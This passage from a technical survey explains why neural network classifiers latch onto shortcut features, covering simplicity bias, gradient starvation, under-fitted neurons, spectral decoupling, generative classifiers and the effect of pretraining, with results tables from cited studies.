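The third dataset used real images, with each example joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and combining several networks all failed to help. It also reports finding networks that do use the photograph by selecting the largest components in a network's spectrum, so solutions that use the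 harder feature exist even though ordinary training did not reach them.

These datasets are an extreme case because the simple feature was never wrong, so the network didn't need to learn anything else. Natural shortcuts usually have exceptions. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) varied the number of exceptions in Waterbirds while keeping the training set the same size, then fine-tuned an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet on each version. The table shows each fine-tuned network's accuracy on birds in the less common setting.

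| Training birds in the less common setting | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 84% |
| 25% | 95% | 74% |
| 5% | 78% | 46% |
| 0% | 34% | 22% |

A network that used only the background would score 0% in the last row. This network learned something about the birds even with no exceptions in its training data, so its bias was weaker than in the artificial datasets. But at 5%, it still got more than half the waterbirds on land wrong.

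Networks can learn to rely on simple cues even when other cues predict the label better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained to classify textures often used a few coarse, low-frequency patterns, although a larger set of fine patterns was more predictive.

### Why simple rules win

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines simplicity bias and shows that networks with one hidden layer have it. Researchers have proposed several explanations for simplicity bias in deeper networks.

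Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. A learner in their theory picks the rule that gives the shortest total description of the labels:

total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections needed for the examples.

Suppose, for example, that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs another 0.5 bits per training example to correct its errors, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1 per example. The intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but 0.4 fewer per example, so its total description is shorter only when there are more than 2,500 examples. With fewer, the shortcut's is shorter. In a semi-synthetic test, the features neural networks used changed with the amount of data in the order the theory predicts.

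The theory also explains the digit-and-photograph result. When both rules predict every label perfectly, neither needs corrections, so the network learns the simpler one however much data there is. The theory also implies that if the unreliable cue is the more complex one, extra data can make a network start using it, so a smaller dataset gives some protection.

*Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks first learn the average appearance of each class, then how pairs of input values vary together, and later more intricate patterns. It also suggests that networks may instead favour whatever patterns occur most often in the training data, and that the most common patterns in nature happen to be simple. If so, pretraining on different data could change which cues a network learns easily.

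Removing simplicity bias altogether would be a mistake. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews work linking this bias to the ability of large networks to generalize at all. Without it, a network could fit the training data with any of countless complicated rules.

### Where shortcuts sit in a network

If a shortcut were confined to one layer, an engineer could replace that layer and keep the rest. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are confined in this way by training matched networks on clean and skewed versions of the same data. They added a faint digit to the corner of CIFAR-10 images, matched the backgrounds in Waterbirds to the birds, and made gender predict hair colour in CelebA. In the more strongly skewed version, 127 out of 128 images followed the misleading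 pattern. They then tested all the networks on clean data.

The team divided each network into six blocks, the last being the head, and trained hybrids in which some blocks learned from clean data and the others from skewed data. Both kinds of block learned at the same time and from the same underlying images, so the skew was the only difference between them. Writing er for the error rate on clean test data, they measured two effects of the early blocks:

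encoding = er(all skewed) − er(early clean, late skewed)

forgetting = er(early skewed, late clean) − er(all clean)

Encoding is the error that disappears if the early blocks never train on skewed data. Forgetting is the extra error that remains even when the later blocks train on clean data, because the early blocks no longer supply good core features.

The damage came from blocks acting together, with earlier ones encoding the misleading cue and later ones losing the core features. When one block of an ImageNet network learned from the watermarked images and the other five from clean ones, the network showed at most 10% of the extra error of a network trained entirely on the watermarked images. This held in all four architectures tested. The depth of encoding depended on the cue. In a small vision transformer, about 80% of the watermark encoding occurred in the second and third blocks,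 while 59% of the gender encoding occurred in the fifth.

The head still had a large influence. Training only the head on clean data and every other block on skewed data removed 67% to 88% of the error that skewed training added. An 18-layer network on Waterbirds had an error of 2.1% with clean training and 18.2% with skewed training. Training only its head on clean data removed 67% of the difference, leaving an error of about 7.4%, more than three times the error with clean training.

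The opposite hybrid, a skewed head on clean features, produced at most 0.6% of the extra error on the watermarked images and Waterbirds, but 17.5% on CelebA in one architecture. A head can hardly use a shortcut that its features don't carry, which suggests how pretrained features might protect a network. However, the clean features in this experiment came from data in which the cue was useless for the same task. General pretraining doesn't guarantee this, since information about backgrounds may well help a network recognize ImageNet's classes.

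### Whether a new head removes the shortcut

Le and colleagues looked at single neurons in the layer just before the head. For each neuron, they computed a heat map of the image regions it responds to and measured how much of that area fell on the spurious object:

s = average over images of (area of focus on the spurious object / total area of focus).

A neuron that responds only to the spurious object has a score of 1. Besides Waterbirds, the team used a set of skin photographs in which coloured calibration patches appear next to 47% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. To test for the shortcut, they added patches to photographs of malignant lesions. A fine-tuned 18-layer convolutional network then recognized only 37% of these cancers.

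Some neurons in the convolutional network specialized in the patch, with scores above 0.7. Vision transformers had no such distinct group. Their scores were lower overall, and some of the components that combine information across the image attended to both the lesion and the patch. The low scores may partly reflect the method, because heat maps for transformers tend to spread over the whole picture. Either way, an engineer can't simply find the shortcut neurons in a transformer and switch them off. Even in the convolutional network, switching off the highest-scoring neurons raised accuracy on the patched cancers only from 37% to 40%.

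Retraining the head worked far better. The team kept all the features fixed and fitted a new head to data in which every combination of label and spurious attribute was equally common:

| Data and network | Worst-group accuracy, old head | Worst-group accuracy, new head | Average s, old head | Average s, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, convolutional | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Skin, transformer | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
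| Waterbirds, convolutional | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Waterbirds, transformer | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Accuracy rose sharply, but the average score barely changed. The new head had stopped using many neurons, but those it kept were, on average, about as spurious as the full set used before. It must therefore have combined them in a way that cancelled much of the shortcut's influence.

Replacing the head is therefore a good repair, but it has clear limits. The new head must be trained on balanced data, so someone has to know the shortcut and collect examples where it fails. Training on the old, biased data would not discourage the new head from using the shortcut. A new head also cannot recover core features that the earlier layers have lost, as seems to have happened in the MultiCelebA networks that Uselis and Oh examined. And because the spurious features are still in the network,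 a head trained later may use them again.

Pruning deeper into the network removes more of the shortcut but risks lowering accuracy. A method that pruned 48% of the whole skin network lowered the average score from 0.40 to 0.18, with a worst-group accuracy of 73%. In another experiment, Le and colleagues removed the connections that seemed responsible for patches. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, evidently because some of those connections also helped to recognize cancer.

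### Generative classifiers

Pretraining is not the only way to change which cues a network uses. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given input x, and any cue that predicts the label will do. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the whole input given the label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

predicted label = the y that maximizes p(x | y) · p(y).

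A generative classifier has to account for the bird as well as the water when it models a picture of a waterbird. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) uses diffusion models for images, which learn to remove noise from a picture. The classifier adds noise to the test image, has the model remove it under each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error. For text, the classifier starts a language model from a marker for each label in turn and chooses the label that makes the text most probable.

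The team trained all the classifiers from scratch. FMoW contains satellite photographs, and CivilComments contains online comments that the model must classify as toxic or harmless. The figures under distribution shift are OOD accuracy for Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy on OOD data for FMoW, and worst-group accuracy for the others.

| Dataset | Ordinary, ID | Generative, ID | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, shifted |
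|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The gain on Waterbirds is the largest, but it follows the same trend line as the ordinary classifiers, so better ID accuracy accounts for it. Effective robustness appeared on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17, but on CivilComments ID accuracy also fell by more than ten points.

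To find out why the method works, Li and colleagues compared the training signal from comments that fit the shortcut. This signal soon faded almost to nothing in an ordinary classifier but stayed strong throughout training in the generative one. They also trained an ordinary classifier to model the text as an extra task, without reference to the label. Its worst-group accuracy was about 35%, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier of the same size, so learning to model the text was not enough without tying it to the label.

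The image models used a pretrained component to compress the pictures, so pretraining might explain their results. Replacing that component with a simple compression fitted to each dataset lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, but raised OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 from 90.8% to 93.8%. Pretraining therefore explains part of the Waterbirds result but none of the Camelyon17 result.

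Generative classifiers favour features that vary little within a class. In a simplified problem with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noisy ones, a linear generative classifier put almost no weight on the spurious feature after 16 examples, while logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, needed thousands. Making the core feature four times as variable caused the generative classifier to do worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. Classifying images with a diffusion model is also slow, because the model must process each image many times for every possible label.

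### Large learning rates

A much easier change is to raise the learning rate, the step size η in gradient descent. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at a range of learning rates, in most cases until the networks classified every training example correctly. They then tested the networks on data without the spurious correlation or, for CelebA, on the group with the lowest accuracy. Accuracy on these tests generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable.

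| Dataset and network | Lowest accuracy across learning rates | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, small fully connected network | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits, 18-layer network | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured digits, 50-layer network | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Digits joined to photographs, 18-layer network | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA, pretrained vision transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

The proposed mechanism starts early in training, when the network has learned only the shortcut, so it classifies most examples correctly and gets the few exceptions wrong. Large steps make the weights grow quickly, which widens the gap g between the scores of the two classes. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^−g) for a correct answer and ln(1 + e^g) for a wrong one, so as g grows, the loss becomes very large for wrong answers and falls to almost zero for correct ones.

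Suppose that 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, as in the coloured digits. With a gap of 2, they account for about 30% of the total loss. With a gap of 6, they account for 98%, so the gradient pushes the network almost entirely towards fixing its mistakes, which it can't do with the shortcut. In the experiments, networks in which exceptions reached a larger share of the loss ended up more accurate on unbiased data. This mechanism can't help when the shortcut fits every training example, because there are no exceptions.

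Other settings can have a similar effect. On the coloured digits, Barsbey and colleagues reached 90.3% by changing only the number of examples per training step and 91.2% by changing only momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Differences of twenty or thirty points from such settings make it hard to judge what pretraining contributes. A network trained from scratch with too low a learning rate may rely heavily on a shortcut, and researchers who compare it with a pretrained network would then credit pretraining with a gain that better tuning could have provided.

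## Under-fitted neurons and the training signal that runs out

A small dataset can leave some neurons' weights close to their random starting values. Pretraining could improve a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs by training these neurons on other data first.

### What counts as an under-fitted neuron

The phrase "under-fitted neuron" has no settled technical definition, but the idea dates back at least to *An introduction to artificial neural networks*, a tutorial from 2001. It discusses a network that took the spectra of stars as input and made reasonably small errors on test data, even though it had about 18,000 weights and only about 55 error measurements to set them. The tutorial suggests that many weights "were essentially not trained" and played no role because they stayed at their small initial values.

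The formula for gradient descent shows how this can happen. Take a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The margin m is the network's score multiplied by y, so it is positive when the answer is right and large when the network is also confident. With the usual loss, ln(1 + e^−m), one step on an example x changes a hidden neuron's incoming weights w by

Δw = η · y · u · 1/(1 + e^m) · x

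if the neuron is active on x, and by zero otherwise. Here η is the step size and u the neuron's outgoing weight.

Two parts of this formula can leave weights untrained. The factor 1/(1 + e^m) can shrink almost to zero on every example before the neuron has learned its feature, a problem called gradient starvation. The final factor, x, means that each step adds a multiple of a training input to w, so w keeps its untrained, random starting value in any direction where no training input has a component. In the extreme case, a neuron that is inactive on every training example receives no updates.

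A network with under-fitted neurons can classify every training example correctly, and gradient starvation occurs because a network already does well on its training data. Both conditions therefore differ from ordinary underfitting, in which the whole model fits the data badly.

Under-fitted neurons also differ from redundant ones, which carry information that other neurons also carry. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained new classifiers on random subsets of the 2,048 neurons just before the head of a network pretrained on ImageNet. With 20% of the neurons, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within 5% of the full layer's. They could discard nine tenths of the neurons for CIFAR-10, half for CIFAR-100 and a fifth for a dataset with 102 kinds of flower and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

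A random subset works because the neurons' outputs overlap. Above a certain size, the subset performs about as well as the same number of principal components, the directions in which the layer's output varies most. A neuron can therefore be redundant even if it is fully trained. The result also doesn't show how many neurons are under-fitted, since a random fifth of the layer would contain many useful neurons even if half the layer were useless.

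### How one feature takes the signal from another

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is close to its maximum of 1 when the network is confidently wrong. It falls to 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. This factor multiplies the training signal for every weight in the network, so when one feature makes the network confident in the right answer, the signal for learning all the other features in that example fades too.

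Suppose every training example contains a shortcut of strength 3 and a core feature of strength 1, and both always agree with the label. A linear classifier gives them weights a and b, which start at zero, so the margin is m = 3a + b. With learning rate η, each step raises a by 3η/(1 + e^m) and b by η/(1 + e^m), so a is always three times b. When the margin reaches 5, the shortcut contributes 4.5 and the core feature 0.5. If the shortcut then disappears, the remaining margin of 0.5 gives a confidence of only 62%. If the shortcut reverses, the margin becomes −4 and the classifier gets the answer wrong.

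Without the shortcut in the training data, the core feature would have reached a margin of 2.6 in the same number of steps. Training for ten times as many steps hardly helps. The core feature then contributes 0.73 to the margin, whereas it would have reached 5.0 without the shortcut.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related case in which the cues differ in frequency. One cue appears in every example of a class and another in only a fraction p of them, and neither appears in the other class. The team proved that the rare cue's margin is at most p times the common cue's. The proof assumes that a straight boundary can separate the classes and that no neuron initially responds to both.

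If training continues until the network is 99.99% confident on examples with only the common cue, that cue's margin is 9.2. A cue that appears in 10% of the examples then has a margin of at most 0.92, so the network is at most 72% confident when it sees this cue alone. For a cue in 1% of the examples, the limit is 52%, which is close to chance. Rarity alone would have a much smaller effect. By a rough estimate, a cue that appeared in 10% of the examples without any competing cue would reach a margin of about 6.9, or 99.9% confidence, in the same training time.

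The team also tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs, after making all the dog pictures brighter and all the cat pictures darker. A standard deep network classified 100% of the altered test pictures correctly but only 43.2% of the original ones, which is worse than guessing. So the animals' shapes had no useful influence on its answers. The network's earlier layers may still contain shape features that the head ignores, as retraining the head has shown for other shortcuts.

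### A formal definition of gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition and a theorem. They approximate the network's scores as a linear function of its weights,

ŷ = Φθ,

where θ lists the changes in the weights since the start of training. The matrix Φ has one row per training example and one column per weight, and each entry is the rate at which that example's score changes with that weight. This approximation becomes exact for infinitely wide networks, whose weights barely move during training.

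Multiplying each row by its example's label (the matrix Y does this) and applying a singular value decomposition gives

YΦ = U S Vᵀ.

Each row of Vᵀ is a feature, which here means a direction in the space of weights. The diagonal matrix S contains the feature strengths s₁, s₂, …, and the entries of U show how much of each feature each example contains. The network's response to the features is z = S Vᵀ θ, and zⱼ* is its response to feature j at the end of training.

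By their Definition 2, feature i starves the gradient for feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0.

In other words, making feature i stronger leaves the trained network with a weaker response to feature j.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which this happens. It assumes a linearized network, two classes, cross-entropy loss with a little weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and two features of unequal strength, s₁² > s₂². The features must also be coupled, meaning that the same examples contain both:

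U = [ √(1−δ²)  −δ ; δ  √(1−δ²) ], with δ small and positive.

Under these assumptions dz₂*/ds₁² < 0, so strengthening the stronger feature reduces the final response to the weaker one. If δ were zero, each feature would belong to a single example and the features would not interact. Pezeshki and colleagues confirmed the effect in a small test with two examples. When they held s₂ at 2 and raised s₁ from 2 to 6, the final response to the first feature grew and the response to the second shrank.

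The theorem's features do not always correspond to what a person would call separate cues. In the invented example above, the shortcut and the core feature always occur in the same proportion, so the decomposition merges them into one feature. The theorem applies to cues that only partly overlap.

Networks outside the theorem's assumptions behave similarly. A two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons, trained on two crescent-shaped clouds of points, one for each class, normally learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. But when the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, changes to the network's design and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curve.

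Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the strongest feature works equally well in training and in use, ignoring weaker ones protects the network from overfitting.

### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling. Ordinary weight decay adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Spectral decoupling penalizes the network's scores instead:

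loss = Σ ln(1 + e^−m) + (λ/2)‖ŷ‖².

A network can usually lower the loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already has or by learning a new one. The penalty discourages the first option, because greater confidence in an old feature also raises the scores of examples that the network already classifies well. With the penalty, the best margin m for a single example satisfies 1/(1 + e^m) = λm, which gives about 3.4 for λ = 0.01. Easy examples stop pushing the margin up once they reach that value, while examples below it still provide a training signal.

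In the linearized theory, the equation for training with weight decay contains the term U S² Uᵀ, which makes each example's influence on training depend on the other examples. The new penalty changes this term to U S² S⁻² Uᵀ, where S² and S⁻² cancel, so each example's influence no longer depends on the others.

The table compares ordinary training with spectral decoupling. The figures are accuracies.

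| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered images | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial examples | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial examples | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits, colour reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

The method's effect is clearest on the coloured digits. The networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images, and a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even a perfect shape detector would score 75%. The networks trained with and without spectral decoupling both scored 9.4% on blank coloured images, so both had learned the colour. The one trained with spectral decoupling had also learned the shapes, which outweighed the colour when both were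 present.

These results probably overstate what the method could do in practice. For the coloured digits, the team chose the settings using the reversed-colour test images, which an engineer would not have. For CelebA, they used a variant with a separate target score and penalty strength for each class. This may partly compensate for the rarity of blond hair, so the gain may not come entirely from decoupling. The adversarial examples came from a single attack method, and *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) notes that stronger attacks quickly defeated most proposed defences.

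Spectral decoupling also can't separate cues that always occur together in fixed proportion. In the invented example, training would stop at a margin of about 3.4, with the shortcut still supplying nine tenths of that margin. To separate the cues, the method needs training data with some variation between them, such as a few exceptions to the shortcut.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

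Weights can also stay untrained when the data contain no signal about them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study data that vary in only some of the available directions, like points on a flat sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room. Training on points in the sheet provides no signal about how a neuron should respond to movement away from it.

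Their network has d input values and m hidden neurons (m no longer stands for the margin). The incoming weights start as random numbers with variance 1/d. The outgoing weights are fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m, so only the incoming weights train. The data lie in a subspace with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ directions in which they never vary. Every update to a neuron's weights is a combination of training inputs, so the weights' components in those ℓ directions keep their starting values exactly.

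Melamed and colleagues measured the consequence by the gradient of the network's score with respect to the input, which shows how fast the score changes as the input moves. For an input x₀ in the data subspace, the part of this gradient that points out of the subspace has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md)),

where k is the number of neurons active on x₀. The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights. It follows from adding up the untrained components. In each active neuron, the untrained part has a squared length of about ℓ/d, and the outgoing weight divides this by m. The parts point in random directions, so k of them add up to a squared length of about kℓ/(md). The extra 2 in the bound allows for chance variation.

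CIFAR-10 images give a sense of the size. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values, so d = 3,072. The 216 directions in which the images vary most account for 95% of their variance, which leaves ℓ = 2,856. If half the neurons are active, k/m = 1/2 and the bound is

√(0.5 × 2,856 / (2 × 3,072)) ≈ 0.48.

Moving the image a distance of 1 in the steepest of these directions therefore changes the score by about 0.48 or more. If the score is 5, a move of about 10 should reverse the answer, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant. An image whose input values are about 1 in size has a length of √3,072 ≈ 55, so the move is about a fifth of the image's length. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would have a length of 388, and if the data left the same fraction of directions empty, a move of 10 would be less than 3% of that length. An attacker therefore needs a smaller change,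 relative to the image, when the image has more input values.

CIFAR-10 only approximately fits the assumption. The other 2,856 directions contain the remaining 5% of the variance, and on average each has about 250 times less variance than one of the main 216. The weights in these directions therefore receive a weak training signal instead of none, so the figure of 0.48 is an illustration and not a guarantee for real CIFAR-10 networks.

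A large gradient also doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, because other neurons may switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues proved separately that one exists. Their attack adds up the untrained components of the neurons that oppose the predicted class and subtracts those of the neurons that support it. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so moving in this direction activates the first group more strongly without doing the same to the second. The same direction works for every input with the same predicted class, and the opposite direction works for the other class. However, the proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden neurons with the CIFAR-10 figures. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

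This also qualifies the explanation in the 2001 tutorial. Small untrained weights may have no effect on the score for inputs that resemble the training data, but they do affect it when an input has a component outside the directions that the data span.

### Smaller starting weights and L2 regularization

If the problem comes from random components that training never changes, making them smaller should help. Suppose the starting weights have standard deviation β instead of the usual 1/√d. Melamed and colleagues show that the gradient out of the subspace is then at most β√(2kℓ/m), again with high probability. Halving β therefore halves this bound, and training can still adjust the weights in the directions the data span.

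L2 regularization (weight decay) has the same effect more gradually. Each training step multiplies every untrained component by 1 − ηλ, and no signal from the data counteracts the shrinking, so a fraction (1 − ηλ)^T remains after T steps. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a decay coefficient of λ = 0.0005, 61% remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000. By this reasoning, a long training run with ordinary weight decay should remove most of the problem without any pretraining.

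The team tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, using two datasets: random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in 784-dimensional space, and handwritten digits reduced to the 32 directions in which they vary most. The smaller the first layer's starting weights, the further an attacker had to move the input to change the answer, whether the attack could use all directions or only those outside the data subspace. When the attack had to stay inside the subspace, smaller starting weights made almost no difference, so repairing the untrained directions still leaves weaknesses in the trained ones.

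### Weaknesses that training itself creates

Theory gives some support to the idea that networks are fragile when their weights stay close to random. Wang and colleagues studied very wide two-layer networks in which every neuron's weights stay near their starting values, which is called lazy training. For d-dimensional inputs of length 1, they proved that changing the input by an amount of order 1/√d is enough to reverse the network's answer, whichever training algorithm produced the weights. In their experiments, accuracy on adversarial examples rose when they let the weights move further from their starting values.

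But a network can move far from its initial weights and still not be robust. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) traced adversarial weakness to a "dense mixture" of patterns that training adds to each neuron. In their model, each input combines a few patterns from a large dictionary. Gradient descent teaches each neuron a useful feature, but it also adds a little of every pattern that correlates with the label on average. An ordinary input contains few patterns, so it hardly activates the mixture. An attacker can activate it strongly by adding a tiny amount of many patterns at once.

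Allen-Zhu and Li proved that in this model, a network can classify ordinary inputs almost perfectly and have almost no accuracy on adversarial examples, even with unlimited training data and weight decay. The dense mixture is also largely independent of the random starting weights. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10. For most neurons, the similarity between starting and trained weights was around 0.2 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. One of these networks, with 34 layers, was more than 80% accurate on unaltered images and 0% accurate on adversarial ones. Most of its neurons were evidently not under-fitted in the sense of staying close to their starting weights, so under-fitting can explain at most part of the weakness to adversarial examples.

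### How pretraining might repair under-fitted neurons

The case for pretraining as a remedy is so far mostly inference. For gradient starvation, it runs as follows. If a network already has a strong core feature when fine-tuning begins, the head can start using it before the shortcut makes the network confident. In the invented example, the core feature's share of the margin is

c² / (c² + s²),

where c is the strength of the core feature and s that of the shortcut. With c = 1 and s = 3, the share is 10%. If pretraining raised c to 3, the share would be 50%, and at a margin of 5 the core feature would contribute 2.5 instead of 0.5.

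This helps only if pretraining strengthens the core feature more than the shortcut. Pretraining that tripled the strength of both would leave the shares unchanged. Pretraining doesn't prevent the problem in every case, since the network that Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned on CelebA started from pretrained weights and still did badly on its worst group.

The update formula implies that fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves the weights unchanged in every direction that the dataset lacks, as in plain logistic regression. A network trained from scratch therefore keeps its random initial values in those directions, while a pretrained one keeps whatever it learned from its larger dataset. If the pretraining data included night photographs and the new task's data do not, the pretrained network may still handle dark images well. It may also handle them badly, because nothing in the new data corrects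 the inherited weights.

The same reasoning suggests that pretraining should help more with natural shifts than with adversarial examples. A new camera or region changes images in ways that a large collection of photographs probably covers. An attacker can choose directions in which hardly any photographs vary, where pretrained weights may be no better fitted than random ones. Consistent with this, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that pretraining does not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples. Their observation predates most of today's large pretraining datasets, so it is weak evidence about current models.

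Neither Pezeshki and colleagues nor Melamed and colleagues compared pretrained with random starting weights, so their experiments don't test these arguments directly. To test the second argument directly, researchers could take a pretrained network and replace its weights with random values only in directions that the new task's data lack. If inherited weights explain the robustness, OOD accuracy should fall while ID accuracy stays the same. To test the gradient starvation argument, researchers could fine-tune one network from pretrained weights and train another from scratch to the same ID accuracy. They could then use the neuron scores that Le and colleagues developed to check whether fewer neurons in the fine-tuned network respond mainly to the spurious object.

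### Features missing from pretrained networks

Pretraining also uses gradient descent, so it can starve features of training signal just as training on a small dataset can. Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* that a network stops learning new features once the ones it has are good enough for the pretraining task. A feature that adds little to that task may be essential for a later one, and fine-tuning on a small dataset may not recover it.

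They illustrate this with a problem that has two possible features, φ₁ and φ₂. Positive examples lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and negative ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pretraining data mix four tasks, each of which uses three of these points. No straight line separates all four points, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest one and gets the other three right. It needs only one feature for this, say φ₁. A new linear head on φ₁ can then solve the two tasks that require separating one positive point from both negative ones. It can't solve the other two, which require separating one negative point from both positive ones, because the negative point's φ₁ value lies between those of the positive points. The network therefore fails on half of its pretraining tasks, and more data from the same mixture would not help.

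Yang and colleagues studied networks trained on images that join a handwritten digit to a second picture. During pretraining, the digit agreed with the label 99% of the time. They then froze the pretrained layers and trained a new head on balanced data, in which the digit no longer predicted the label. The table compares this with training the whole network on the balanced data.

| Second picture | Whole network trained on balanced data | Biased pretraining, new head |
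|---|---|---|
| Item of clothing | 97% | 94% |
| Photograph | 90% | 81% |

The harder feature lost more, as we would expect from gradient starvation. But losses of 3 and 9 points are modest for such a strong shortcut, and the pretrained layers evidently still contained much of what the task needed.

If a network misses features by chance, networks trained from different random starting weights should miss different ones. Yang and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed training budget among several 50-layer networks, all pretrained on ImageNet. For each dataset, they trained one linear classifier on the networks' combined final features.

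| Networks combined | Training steps for each | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% | 91.2% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% | 92.7% |
| 5 | 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% | 92.8% |

Five briefly trained networks did slightly worse on ImageNet than one fully trained network but 12.5 points better on iNaturalist. Evidently each network had learned enough features for ImageNet, and the other four added features that helped only on other datasets.

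Part of the gain could come from giving the classifier five times as many features, but more neurons help mainly when they carry different information. In an earlier experiment that Yang and colleagues describe, four combined networks reached 46.6% on iNaturalist, while one wider network with the same number of weights reached 37.3%, no better than a single network of ordinary size. This fits with Nanda and colleagues' finding that, at least on easy tasks such as CIFAR-10, most of one network's neurons add little to what a random subset already provides.

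Yang and colleagues also point to models of DNA sequences, where pretraining on large amounts of data has often failed to beat small networks trained directly on each task. On one set of genomic tasks, the best pretrained model averaged 0.725, while a method that trained networks of about 10 million weights without pretraining averaged 0.761. Missing features may be the reason, but a pretraining task poorly suited to the later tasks would produce the same result.

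As in the tunnel experiments, these comparisons involve training a new head, so they don't measure robustness to changed conditions. Most of them also compare pretraining with a strong baseline, direct training on plenty of suitable data. Engineers usually turn to transfer learning because they lack such data. A network trained from scratch on a few thousand biased examples also faces gradient starvation, and it has seen far less variety. A pretrained network can therefore miss important features and still have more of them than a network trained from scratch. If an engineer suspects that a pretrained network lacks a feature the task needs, combining it with others trained from different starting weights may supply that feature, but every network then has to run on every input.

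## Natural shifts and how starting weights decide behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Pretraining often helps with natural shifts, such as a new camera, a new hospital or a different style of writing, but the benefit varies greatly between shifts. A theorem about linear classifiers suggests why. If the training data never vary in some direction, they determine how the classifier treats familiar kinds of input, but its response to changes in that direction depends on its starting weights.

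### Language models on unfamiliar text

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared thirteen language models on seven datasets. Each shift came from splitting a dataset or pairing two similar ones. In one, models learned to tell positive from negative opinions in critics' short film reviews, then classified long reviews by ordinary viewers. Other shifts were from reviews of one cuisine to reviews of another, or from one news outlet to another.

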